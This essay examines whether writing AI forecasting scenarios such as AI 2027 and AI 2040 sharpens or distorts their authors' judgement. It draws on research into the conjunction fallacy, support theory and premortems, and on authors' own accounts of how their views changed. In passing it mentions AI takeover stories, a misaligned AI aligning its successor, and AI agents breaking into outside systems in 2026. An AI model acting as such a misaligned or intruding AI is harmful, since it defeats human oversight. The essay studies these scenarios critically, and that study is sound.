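A scenario writer can expect to find that they understand a takeover, or a treaty, less well than they thought, and may keep the same opinion anyway. This can be reasonable. A voter who can't explain how a carbon market sets its price may still trust the economists who recommend one. But when someone claims that a capable AI would take over because it would be capable, the mechanism is a large part of the claim, and it is harder to see why they should stay as confident after finding that they can't explain it.

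### Assuming that a plan has failed

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, people who are about to start a project imagine that it has already failed and write down why. Collins's *The premortem* summarises a 2010 test in which Beth Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

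The experiment measured confidence in the plan, and nobody could say how well the plan would have worked, so it doesn't show that the less confident students were closer to the truth. There is a similar problem with the popular claim that this kind of exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The claim comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who measured how many reasons people could produce for an event, not whether those reasons were correct.

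When the AI Futures Project found that its treaty needed verification technology that didn't exist, it added a crash development programme to the story. An author who fills every gap this way may finish the draft more confident than when they started, even though each fix adds an assumption.

### A detailed story seems more likely

In other experiments, people became more confident in something when it was spelled out. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, because whenever both happen, each does. People often judge the combination to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

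In the best-known experiment, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared a great deal about social justice as a student. Most participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

They also tested scenarios about the future. In April 1982 they asked 245 students for the probability of various events in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. In each case one group judged an outcome by itself and another judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating:

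| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

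The forecasters gave the story in which Russia invades Poland and relations then break off more than three times the probability of the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it natural to judge how likely the break would be if Russia did invade. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the whole story, although they should also allow for the invasion being unlikely.

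In another of their questions, students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked some possible findings by likelihood. One was that he had killed an employee, and for half the students it included a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. Without the motive, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict, and with it 50% did. Adding the motive can only make the finding less probable, because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. When a critic complains of a missing mechanism, scenario writers are advised to supply one, which improves the story in the same way. Readers will then probably find the conclusion more likely, whether or not the mechanism is any good.

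The forecasters have a decent defence. Reading about Poland reminded one group of a way relations might break down, and perhaps the other group hadn't thought of it. In that case the mistake was the low estimate of 0.14%. The experiment can't settle this, because it shows only that the two groups' answers are inconsistent. Similarly, a scenario author has a reason to raise their estimate if writing the story brought up a route to takeover they had never considered, but not if they already knew the route and merely described it well.

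Gigerenzer (1991) criticised this line of research. He argued that on one major interpretation, probability theory doesn't apply to single events such as whether Linda is a bank teller, so people who break its rules in such cases haven't made an error. An AI takeover would be a single event too. Still, anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing one needs some estimate of its probability, and would be foolish to bet more on "China steals the weights and AI takes over" than on "AI takes over".

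### Imagining that it happened

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without an added cause. Shortly before the 1976 American election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought him more likely to win. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but their predictions of how many games it would win didn't change. Students who also explained the imagined event gave the same answers as those who only imagined it.

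In an earlier experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later commit suicide, or contribute to the Peace Corps. Participants rated whichever event they had explained as more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. A later study by Craig Anderson found that people who had explained an invented theory about society remained more confident in it a week later. Repeating the exercise strengthens the effect, so working on one story for a year could make its author overconfident in it.

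In his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) argued that explaining or imagining an event raises people's confidence in it because they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This assumption changes what other evidence they look for and how they interpret it, which disadvantages the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

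Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* by treating each year as though it had already happened and then writing the next. This is a good way to work out the consequences of earlier events, but if Koehler is right, it also reliably makes writers more confident in the years they have already written. The premortem probably works for the same reason. People who assume that a plan has failed start to think failure likely, which is useful if they were too confident to begin with.

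### Listing the possibilities

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published a general account of such effects, called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, roughly how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. When somebody unpacks a description, by replacing it with a list of the particular ways it could come true, its total support usually goes up, because people are reminded of possibilities or find them more striking.

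Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Some put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% when judged as a whole and 53% when judged in parts. The separate estimates for all causes added up to 126%. About 92% of deaths were natural, so the separate estimates were closer to the truth for natural causes but further from it for unnatural ones.

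Leaving causes off a list makes people underestimate them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with branches for problems such as the battery and the ignition, and asked them how often each was the cause. People who saw the full tree gave about 8% to the branch for all other problems. Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches. Those causes now belonged under "other", which should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics did much the same. An "other" box such as the ones Barrett and Baum drew in their tree of AI catastrophe is therefore likely to receive much less weight than it should.

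Experts on world politics can also judge an outcome more likely when they consider specific ways it could happen. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked specialists about events such as the Cuban missile crisis. Some considered the more violent ways it could have ended one at a time, for example whether the fighting would have stayed in the Caribbean and whether it would have become nuclear. They gave violent endings a higher probability than colleagues who judged them as a single group. When the researchers added the probability of a peaceful ending, the total exceeded 100%, although the crisis could only have ended peacefully or violently.

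Tetlock found the same with forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had people work through detailed scenarios about whether Canada would break up and about Japan's future. Afterwards, their probabilities for the possible futures again added up to more than 100%. He divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. The foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenarios distorted their probabilities more, because foxes were willing to take each scenario seriously.

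The hedgehogs, experts with strong theories and a preference for firm explanations, had the opposite fault. They were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have turned out differently. If the same holds for AI, a detailed scenario will be least useful to people whose theory already allows only one outcome, and an open-minded reader may be persuaded by several incompatible scenarios in turn.

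### How the two effects fit together

Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood something, while Carroll asked them how likely an event was. Someone can learn that they don't understand how a zip works and still be certain that it will close.

The participants' tasks also differed. In the first group of experiments, they had to produce each link in a chain themselves, and they got stuck. Tversky and Kahneman gave their participants the link, and Carroll's students only had to picture a result. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, show why the difficulty might matter. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Recalling twelve was harder, and the people who did so rated themselves as less assertive despite having twice as many examples, apparently because they took the effort as a sign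 that there wasn't much to recall.

This suggests that someone writing a single detailed AI scenario will lose confidence at the steps that are hard to write and gain confidence wherever the story flows. Kokotajlo's remark that the exercise made it painfully obvious how little he knew sounds like the first effect. The AI Futures Project admits to some of the second. An author can easily experience both, and finish with the belief that takeover is more likely than they had thought and that they understand it less well.

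Readers are in a worse position than writers because they never get stuck on how the robots are built. They see a smooth sequence of causes and effects, much as the forecasters in Istanbul did. If this is right, *AI 2027* should have raised its readers' estimates more reliably than its authors'. A researcher could test this by giving some people the whole story and others only its ending, then asking both groups how likely the ending is.

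It is hard to say how large these effects would be for AI. The students spent minutes on tasks that didn't matter to them, and the conjunction experiments used events that people already thought very improbable, so the results don't show that writing a story triples its author's estimate of takeover. Rozenblit and Keil also chose devices with known mechanisms, so an expert could explain a zip to anyone who had failed to. No expert can do that for superintelligence, so a writer who can't explain a step may not be able to tell whether they are ignorant or the step is impossible. But the effects probably run in the same direction for AI. Professional forecasters committed the conjunction fallacy, and Tetlock found inflated totals among specialists in politics. Both groups are fairly similar to the people who write AI scenarios.

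### Keeping the probabilities apart from the story

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way of setting probabilities. Stories make an outcome seem more probable when it comes about through a series of likely steps, as the success of a plan does. The plan's failure may be just as probable, but it can happen in many ways that each look unlikely, so no single story conveys its total probability. A success story like *AI 2040* can therefore make a treaty seem more promising than it is. The dispute over multiplying steps in takeover arguments concerns the opposite danger, that people who work only with numbers will arrive at probabilities that are too low.

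An author can guard against some of this by writing down their probabilities before starting the story. If their probability of takeover has risen from 20% to 35% by the end, they should be able to say what they learned that justifies the increase.

Rewording the question can also reduce such errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure than the first. The share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when the question was about 100 particular men, and to 11% with both changes. An AI forecaster could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI takes over, and in how many of those somebody steals a model first. Possible futures are harder to picture and count than actual men,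 though, so this may help less with AI.

Sieck (2007) reports two experiments in which people became less overconfident when they judged each possible answer independently. This suggests that overconfidence comes partly from focusing on one option. The finding supports estimating the chance of a treaty or a takeover separately from the story that includes it, though the experiments didn't test stories.

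### Writing several branches

There is better evidence for writing more than one ending. In three experiments reported in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), some people explained one hypothetical outcome and others explained two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, even when the second wasn't its opposite.

Hirt and Markman also tested why explaining a second outcome changes people's forecasts. For example, when a pupil with special needs moves to an ordinary class, their marks may improve, stay the same or get worse. If people average the outcomes they have explained, those who explain "improve" and "stay the same" should be more hopeful than those who explain "get worse" and "stay the same". If explaining a second outcome instead prompts people to think of further possibilities, the two groups should make the same forecast. The results supported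 the second account, but the alternative had to be plausible. A token happy ending that a scenario's author doesn't believe will probably do little good.

These results seem to conflict with Tetlock's, since his experts considered several futures and gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The likely reason for the difference is that Hirt and Markman's participants made one judgement about an event, so an argument for one outcome counted against the others. Tetlock's experts gave each future its own probability, so they could raise one without lowering the others. An author with several branches should therefore make the probabilities add up to 100%, including a share for outcomes they haven't written.

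Suppose, in the terms of support theory, that someone's support for takeover is 2 and their support for no takeover is 8, so they judge takeover to be 20% likely. They write a detailed takeover story, which doubles its support to 4 and raises their estimate to 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. If they then write about futures without a takeover in equal detail, and the support for those doubles to 16, their estimate returns to 20%. They keep whatever they learned from writing the stories, and their estimate is no longer distorted by having written only one.

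The branches also need to separate early. *AI 2027* has two endings, but both come after the theft of the model and after AI has taken over most programming. Somebody who reads both therefore imagines those events twice without imagining a 2027 in which they don't happen.

### Letting others attack the steps

An author can find some of the flaws in an argument alone. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) noted that people who say they are absolutely certain of an answer are wrong about 20% of the time, and are willing to bet money on being right. In their own experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions and wrote down reasons. Writing a reason against the answer they had picked brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing a reason for it didn't. Defending a view can also make a person's judgement worse. In an experiment reported by Sieck (1999), people who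 gave reasons for their ratings of analogies between pairs of stories rated the analogies as sounder than a control group did, and were worse at telling real parallels from superficial ones. An author who writes a long defence of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons may therefore overrate it.

Outside critics seem to help more when their disagreement is real. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking. A scenario team would probably gain more from an hour with someone like Max Harms, who doubts that China would steal the model at the point in the story where it does, than from asking a colleague to pretend to doubt it.

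The closest thing to a test of scenario methods against real events is a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues described its first two years in 2014. In the first year, they randomly assigned volunteers to no training, probability training, or scenario training, which taught them to imagine more futures and to keep the probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Both kinds of training made forecasts more accurate, and probability training helped somewhat more. Forecasters who worked in teams, where they had to explain their reasons to one another, also did better than those who worked alone. Most of the questions had answers within a year, so the tournament can't show whether the same habits help with a scenario that runs to 2040.

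## How often scenario writing has changed its authors' views

The volunteers in that tournament answered short questions that other people had set. For people who write long scenarios about AI, the most direct evidence is their own accounts of how the work affected their views. Some noticed something new or decided a different job was urgent, and some changed a date or a probability. These changes don't always happen together. For example, an author can learn a lot about how a treaty might fail and still give it the same chance of success.

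The table lists the documented cases. The entry on dates relies on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts year by year.

| Author | Scenario | What changed | Kind of change | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | He thought of the struggle over what chatbots say about their feelings | Consideration | Kokotajlo, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* |
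| Kokotajlo | Unpublished, written at OpenAI | He realised that trailing companies would call for regulation | Consideration | Kokotajlo, in the same interview |
| Kokotajlo's team | War games for *AI 2027* | They saw that lie detectors could make a treaty enforceable | Consideration | Kokotajlo, in the same interview |
| Scott Alexander | *AI 2027* | He updated on ten topics, but stayed sceptical about one | Considerations and a priority | Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten |
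| Lifland's team | Hopeful ending of *AI 2027* | They found that they couldn't write a believable long slowdown | Consideration | Lifland, to Filan |
| Lifland's team | *AI 2027* | They still expected misaligned AI | None | Lifland, to Filan |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | *AI 2027* | One median date for AGI moved later and the other earlier | Forecast | AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2040* | Verification technology became urgent | Priority | The project |
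| Kokotajlo | *AI 2040* | He now wants America to regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it | Priority, cause not given | Rodriguez and Cox |
| Alexander | *AI 2040* | He went from near despair to seeing a best hope | Outlook | Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten |
| Vermeer and colleagues at RAND | Three extinction cases | They began by supposing that no one could describe a convincing case, and ended at "very hard" but possible | Forecast | Vermeer, in Scientific American |
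| Workshop participants, 2024 | Their own five-stage scenarios | Nearly all thought it a good use of time | Not recorded | *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* |

Lifland helped run the 2024 workshop, so the RAND entry is the only one from people with no connection to the AI Futures Project.

### New considerations

Alexander volunteered part-time on *AI 2027* from October 2024, and afterwards published a list of things he had "updated on". Some of these updates came from combining two assumptions in one story. The team assumed that the leading companies' AIs would stay a year or two ahead of the best freely available ones, and that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence would also take a year or two. So when the leading AIs pass the human level, the free ones are only somewhat better than those of 2025, and can't keep the leaders in check. Someone who considered the two assumptions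 separately could easily keep hoping that open models would balance the power of the big companies.

He also came to expect that AI hacking would alarm people before AI bioweapons did, because AIs were improving quickly at programming, hacking needs no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He thought governments would then step in and probably restrict open models, but would be less willing to pause AI development because nobody would want to fall behind China's automated hackers. Still, some rules might already exist by the time AI could help make a pathogen. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems fit the start of this scenario.

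One item on the list changed Alexander's priorities. If AI improves as fast as it does in the story, there won't be time for a mass campaign or legislation, and safety will depend on a few people inside the companies. He therefore opposed campaigns urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies, and wondered whether more of them should join. He warned that he hadn't checked this idea with people who knew more. If takeoff takes ten years instead, there is time to pass laws, and the case for joining a company is weaker.

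Alexander stayed sceptical about how fast superintelligent AI could automate the physical economy. The best argument he had for rapid automation was Willow Run, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could manage a similar conversion of industry in one year. Alexander admitted that he had only "vague heuristics" for objecting, while his colleagues had researched the question. He helped to write the passage and still didn't believe it, which is slight evidence against the idea that authors come to believe their scenarios simply by writing them.

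It is hard to say how much of the list came from writing the scenario. Alexander was working with people who had thought about these questions for much longer, and he told readers that the research supplements were what made the scenario more than a "cool story". Someone who read the supplements and argued with the team for six months, without writing any of the scenario, might have ended up with much the same list.

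Kokotajlo's examples raise a similar doubt. Jasmine Sun asked him for something he had come to think while writing *AI 2027*. He named the point about trailing companies, which came from the earlier unpublished scenario, and the lie detectors, which came from a war game. She had also asked why his 2021 story was so accurate, and he said that he had followed the field for years and was in some sense only writing down what the experts who tracked it already believed. On that account, most of the story recorded views he already had, except for the chatbot passage, which he credits to going year by year.

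*AI 2027* is the clearest case of authors finding a gap because they couldn't write a scenario. The team tried for a while to write a hopeful ending that would still work if alignment needed much more than a two- or three-month slowdown. Lifland told Filan that they had trouble writing anything realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were so hard to make. In the published ending, a few months happen to be enough. The claim that developers can simply slow down if alignment turns out to be difficult depends on the scenario the team couldn't write.

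Filan suggested, and Lifland agreed, that this ending forecasts what governments would do and does some "wishcasting" about alignment, while the team's next scenario, which became *AI 2040*, would do roughly the reverse. The team had learned which part of the story was hardest to believe, and it dealt with that part in the next scenario by assuming a wise American government.

### Changed forecasts

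Alexander gave no cause when he reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved a year later during the project. Kokotajlo had explained a similar change in his median for AGI in a February 2025 comment that the AI Futures Project later quoted. His main reason was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. It estimates when AI will do about as well as possible on a set of test tasks, then adds time for each remaining gap between those tests and real programming work. Kokotajlo suspected he found the argument convincing because events had already shaped his intuitions, especially the slowdown in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text).

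The project's record of both men's medians for AGI covers the whole period in which they wrote the scenario:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early versions of the team's timelines model, and high scores on a test of research engineering |
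| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: benchmarks and gaps. Lifland: the two versions of the timelines model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and "downlift", evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were moving more slowly than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |

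Neither man says the story itself made a date seem more or less likely. But the team built the timelines model to explain the scenario's dates, so the project did change Lifland's forecast.

The two medians also moved closer together, from eleven years apart when drafting began to three years apart at publication. The two forecasters may have given each other good arguments, or each may have deferred a little to a colleague he respected. Lifland explains his mid-2024 change partly by deference, and he adds that he forgets why he changed his mind.

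Koehler argues in a review of the experiments that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. If so, more than a year of work on a story set in 2027 should have moved both authors' forecasts towards that date. Lifland's moved seven years closer to it, but Kokotajlo's moved a year further away. Two people are too few to separate the effect of the story from the effects of the model, the news and their influence on each other.

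Kokotajlo's forecasts around his 2021 story changed even less. In November 2020 he gave an even chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. His median for AGI was 2029 when he posted the story in August 2021, and it was the same early the next year. Earlier in 2020, before the workshop, his median had fallen from about 2050, and it dropped to 2027 after he joined OpenAI. The early figures are rough because the project inferred some of them from his answers to differently worded questions.

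A published scenario can also lag behind its authors' views. Lifland told Filan that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but that moving the takeoff to 2028, or making it twice as fast, would have meant a lot of rewriting. Early in 2024 one company, probably OpenAI, seemed to be ahead. Closer to publication the team thought the race might be tighter, but they kept the single leading company because changing it would have had "ripple effects" throughout the story. *AI 2027* therefore does not match what its authors believed in April 2025 about either the takeoff or the race.

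Outsiders can overestimate how much authors' views have changed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and other newspapers had compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with forecasts that weren't most likely years. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since the scenario's publication.

Later changes had similar reasons. The AI Futures Project cited new measurements and a revised requirement for its April 2026 update. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence, which the team attributed to better modelling and evidence. The team had by then spent most of a year writing *AI 2040*, but didn't give that as a reason. Kokotajlo also revised his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt Plan A, and explained why on a Lawfare podcast in August, about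 a month after the scenario came out. Since the writing was already finished, the cause was probably something that happened after publication.

### An error that outsiders found

The best-documented correction concerns the timelines model, only about 300 lines of code, behind AI 2027's date for automated programming. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, examined the model in spare time for *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

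One version of the model started from the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady rate. The model gave 45% weight to that rate continuing, 10% to slower growth, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

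Suppose the length of the tasks an AI can do grows superexponentially, with the next doubling taking five months and each later one taking 90% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, after which the AI can do tasks of any length. If each doubling takes 95% as long, the total is 100 months, and if each takes 80% as long, it is 25. The AI's present ability doesn't affect the total, so an AI that can manage one-minute tasks and one that can manage one-hour tasks would become able to do tasks of any length on the same day if their doubling times match. A forecast of this kind therefore depends heavily on how quickly the doubling times shrink, which nobody has measured.

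Much of titotal's critique was that this curve lacked justification. Lifland defends it by arguing that AI will eventually outdo the best people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, and steady doubling can never produce an infinite horizon. This shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but not that it is bending now or how sharply. Lifland told Filan that he sets the rate partly by his own sense of how much easier it is to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks.

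Lifland did not change his view of the growth curve, and the next model gave superexponential growth 90% weight. But he accepted some of titotal's other points and adjusted the model. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already pointed out problems privately, and Lifland updated the model on 8 June 2025, eleven days before titotal's post appeared. titotal thought the update met some of the objections but that most still stood. In July, Lifland pushed his median date for AGI two years further into the future, partly because of corrections to the model.

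Lifland also described an error in how the original model treated AI's help with research. In the model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software improved twice as fast. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more work. Lifland's extreme case is an AI that multiplies research speed by a million when algorithms are already close to perfect. Progress would still be slow because there would be hardly anything left to find.

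In the revised model, if the supply of chips is fixed, the speed of takeoff depends on two numbers: how much accumulated research it takes to make software ten times more efficient, and how much faster the AIs can do research once it is. Suppose each tenfold gain in efficiency requires a hundred times as much accumulated research. Each gain then takes longer than the last if it lets the AIs do research only ten times faster, but less time if it lets them do research a thousand times faster. Critics of a fast takeoff can now argue about those two numbers.

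Readers disagreed about titotal's critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises its substance but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger had already run the code and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but had missed several problems that titotal found, so one careful reader may not be enough to catch a model's flaws.

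This correction is good evidence for publishing details but weaker evidence for writing stories. titotal found the problems in code and graphs, and nobody could have found them by reading in the story that AI automates programming in early 2027. The story probably still helped, because few people would have spent their spare time on a short forecasting program if it hadn't supported a widely discussed scenario.

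Readers can find some gaps in the story itself. In *AI 2027*, people fail to align their AI, but that AI aligns its successor. Filan asked Lifland why the task should be so much easier for the AI. One of Lifland's suggestions was that training pushes AIs towards wanting things like power anyway, so the AI would hardly have to do anything. Filan replied that power for the old AI and power for the new one are different goals, since the successor might take over from its maker. Lifland accepted that this explanation didn't work for the story. He put the most weight on the AI's ability to devote perhaps a thousand times as much thought to the problem as human researchers could. Filan could press this point because the team had written down which AI aligned which other AI, and to what goals.

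### How far to trust the reports

If the accounts are taken at face value, scenario authors often discover new considerations, sometimes change their priorities, and seldom credit the story with changing their forecasts. The accounts are mostly self-reports, and several of the authors want other people to write scenarios, which gives them a reason to remember the useful parts.

Even without that motive, authors can misremember. Kokotajlo told Sun that his first scenario came from a workshop in 2019, then corrected himself when he remembered that *What 2026 looks like* had grown out of it. An author asked years later what a scenario taught him may easily credit it with something he learned from a colleague or the news.

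People who found scenario writing useless have little reason to write about it. AI Impacts meant the 2021 workshop to help participants "better understand" their own views. Its best-known result is Kokotajlo's story. He recalls that many other participants treated the workshop as a fiction exercise and described a day in someone's life in 2035, with no dated events leading up to it. They may have enjoyed the workshop without testing an argument.

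In the only survey, from the 2024 workshop, nearly all of the 23 respondents said the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. The survey measured satisfaction and doesn't show whether anyone found an error. Lifland thought the workshop's main value was as a "forcing function" that got people to do something they already wanted to do. When Romeo Dean and a commenter on the workshop's write-up ran a version for a student group, they dropped the part where people estimated the chances of superintelligence and doom by the end of each other's scenarios, and thought this improved the session. They may have been right, but those estimates were also the part most likely to show where people disagreed.

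Reports that go against their authors' expectations deserve more weight. Alexander had no obvious reason to admit that he still doubted part of a story he had helped to write. Lifland was similarly frank about misalignment, telling Filan that most of the team already expected it and that, although they had tried to stay open, "it's kind of hard to change your view". The RAND team is the only group in the table that set out to show that a danger could not be described concretely and ended up less sure. But it analysed three kinds of threat without writing a dated story, so its case is better evidence for looking for concrete routes than for writing scenarios.

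A few changes also left evidence that outsiders can check. The published text of *AI 2040* includes the crash programme for verification, and Alexander has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology, though he doesn't say the scenario was the reason.

Nobody knows what these authors would have concluded without writing scenarios. The best record of their views before and after is the list of their median forecast dates, which leaves out the chance of takeover and of solving alignment. Abstract arguments about AI most need testing on those two questions.

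### A study that would settle it

Researchers could test directly whether writing a scenario exposes gaps. They would prepare several proposals about AI, each with a flaw that experts had agreed on beforehand. One might be a treaty that depends on inspection equipment nobody has built. They would randomly assign volunteers to three groups and give everyone four hours. One group would write a dated scenario in which the proposal works, another would write the best abstract case for and against it, and the third would read a finished scenario and comment on it. Judges who didn't know which group a person belonged to would count how many of the planted flaws each one found.

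Before starting, everyone would also give probabilities for a list of events and divide an imaginary budget among safety projects. They would do both again at the end and six months later, because some effects of imagining an event may fade. Some of the events should be ones whose outcomes will be known within a year, so the researchers can tell whether forecasts became more accurate or only changed.

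The comparison with abstract argument matters most. If the scenario writers found more of the planted flaws than the abstract-argument group, the method would work as its supporters claim. If they found no more flaws but gave higher probabilities to whatever they had written about, and their forecasts were no more accurate, writing would mainly make a view more vivid. The reading group's results would show whether people need to write a scenario themselves or can get most of the benefit from reading someone else's.

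The study would have to be much larger than the 2024 workshop. If 30% of people writing abstract arguments would notice a given flaw and 50% of people writing scenarios would, the study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several proposals would reduce that number.

Four hours is also far less than the months Kokotajlo spent on *What 2026 looks like*, and a long project may teach its authors things that a short one can't. Teams that record their probabilities before starting a long project could also record their main reasons and planned priorities, and give a sealed copy to somebody outside the project. Whenever they changed their minds, they could add a dated note saying whether the cause was a passage they couldn't write, a critic, a new measurement or a conversation. This would take a few hours, and they wouldn't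 have to rely on memory for the reasons a year later.
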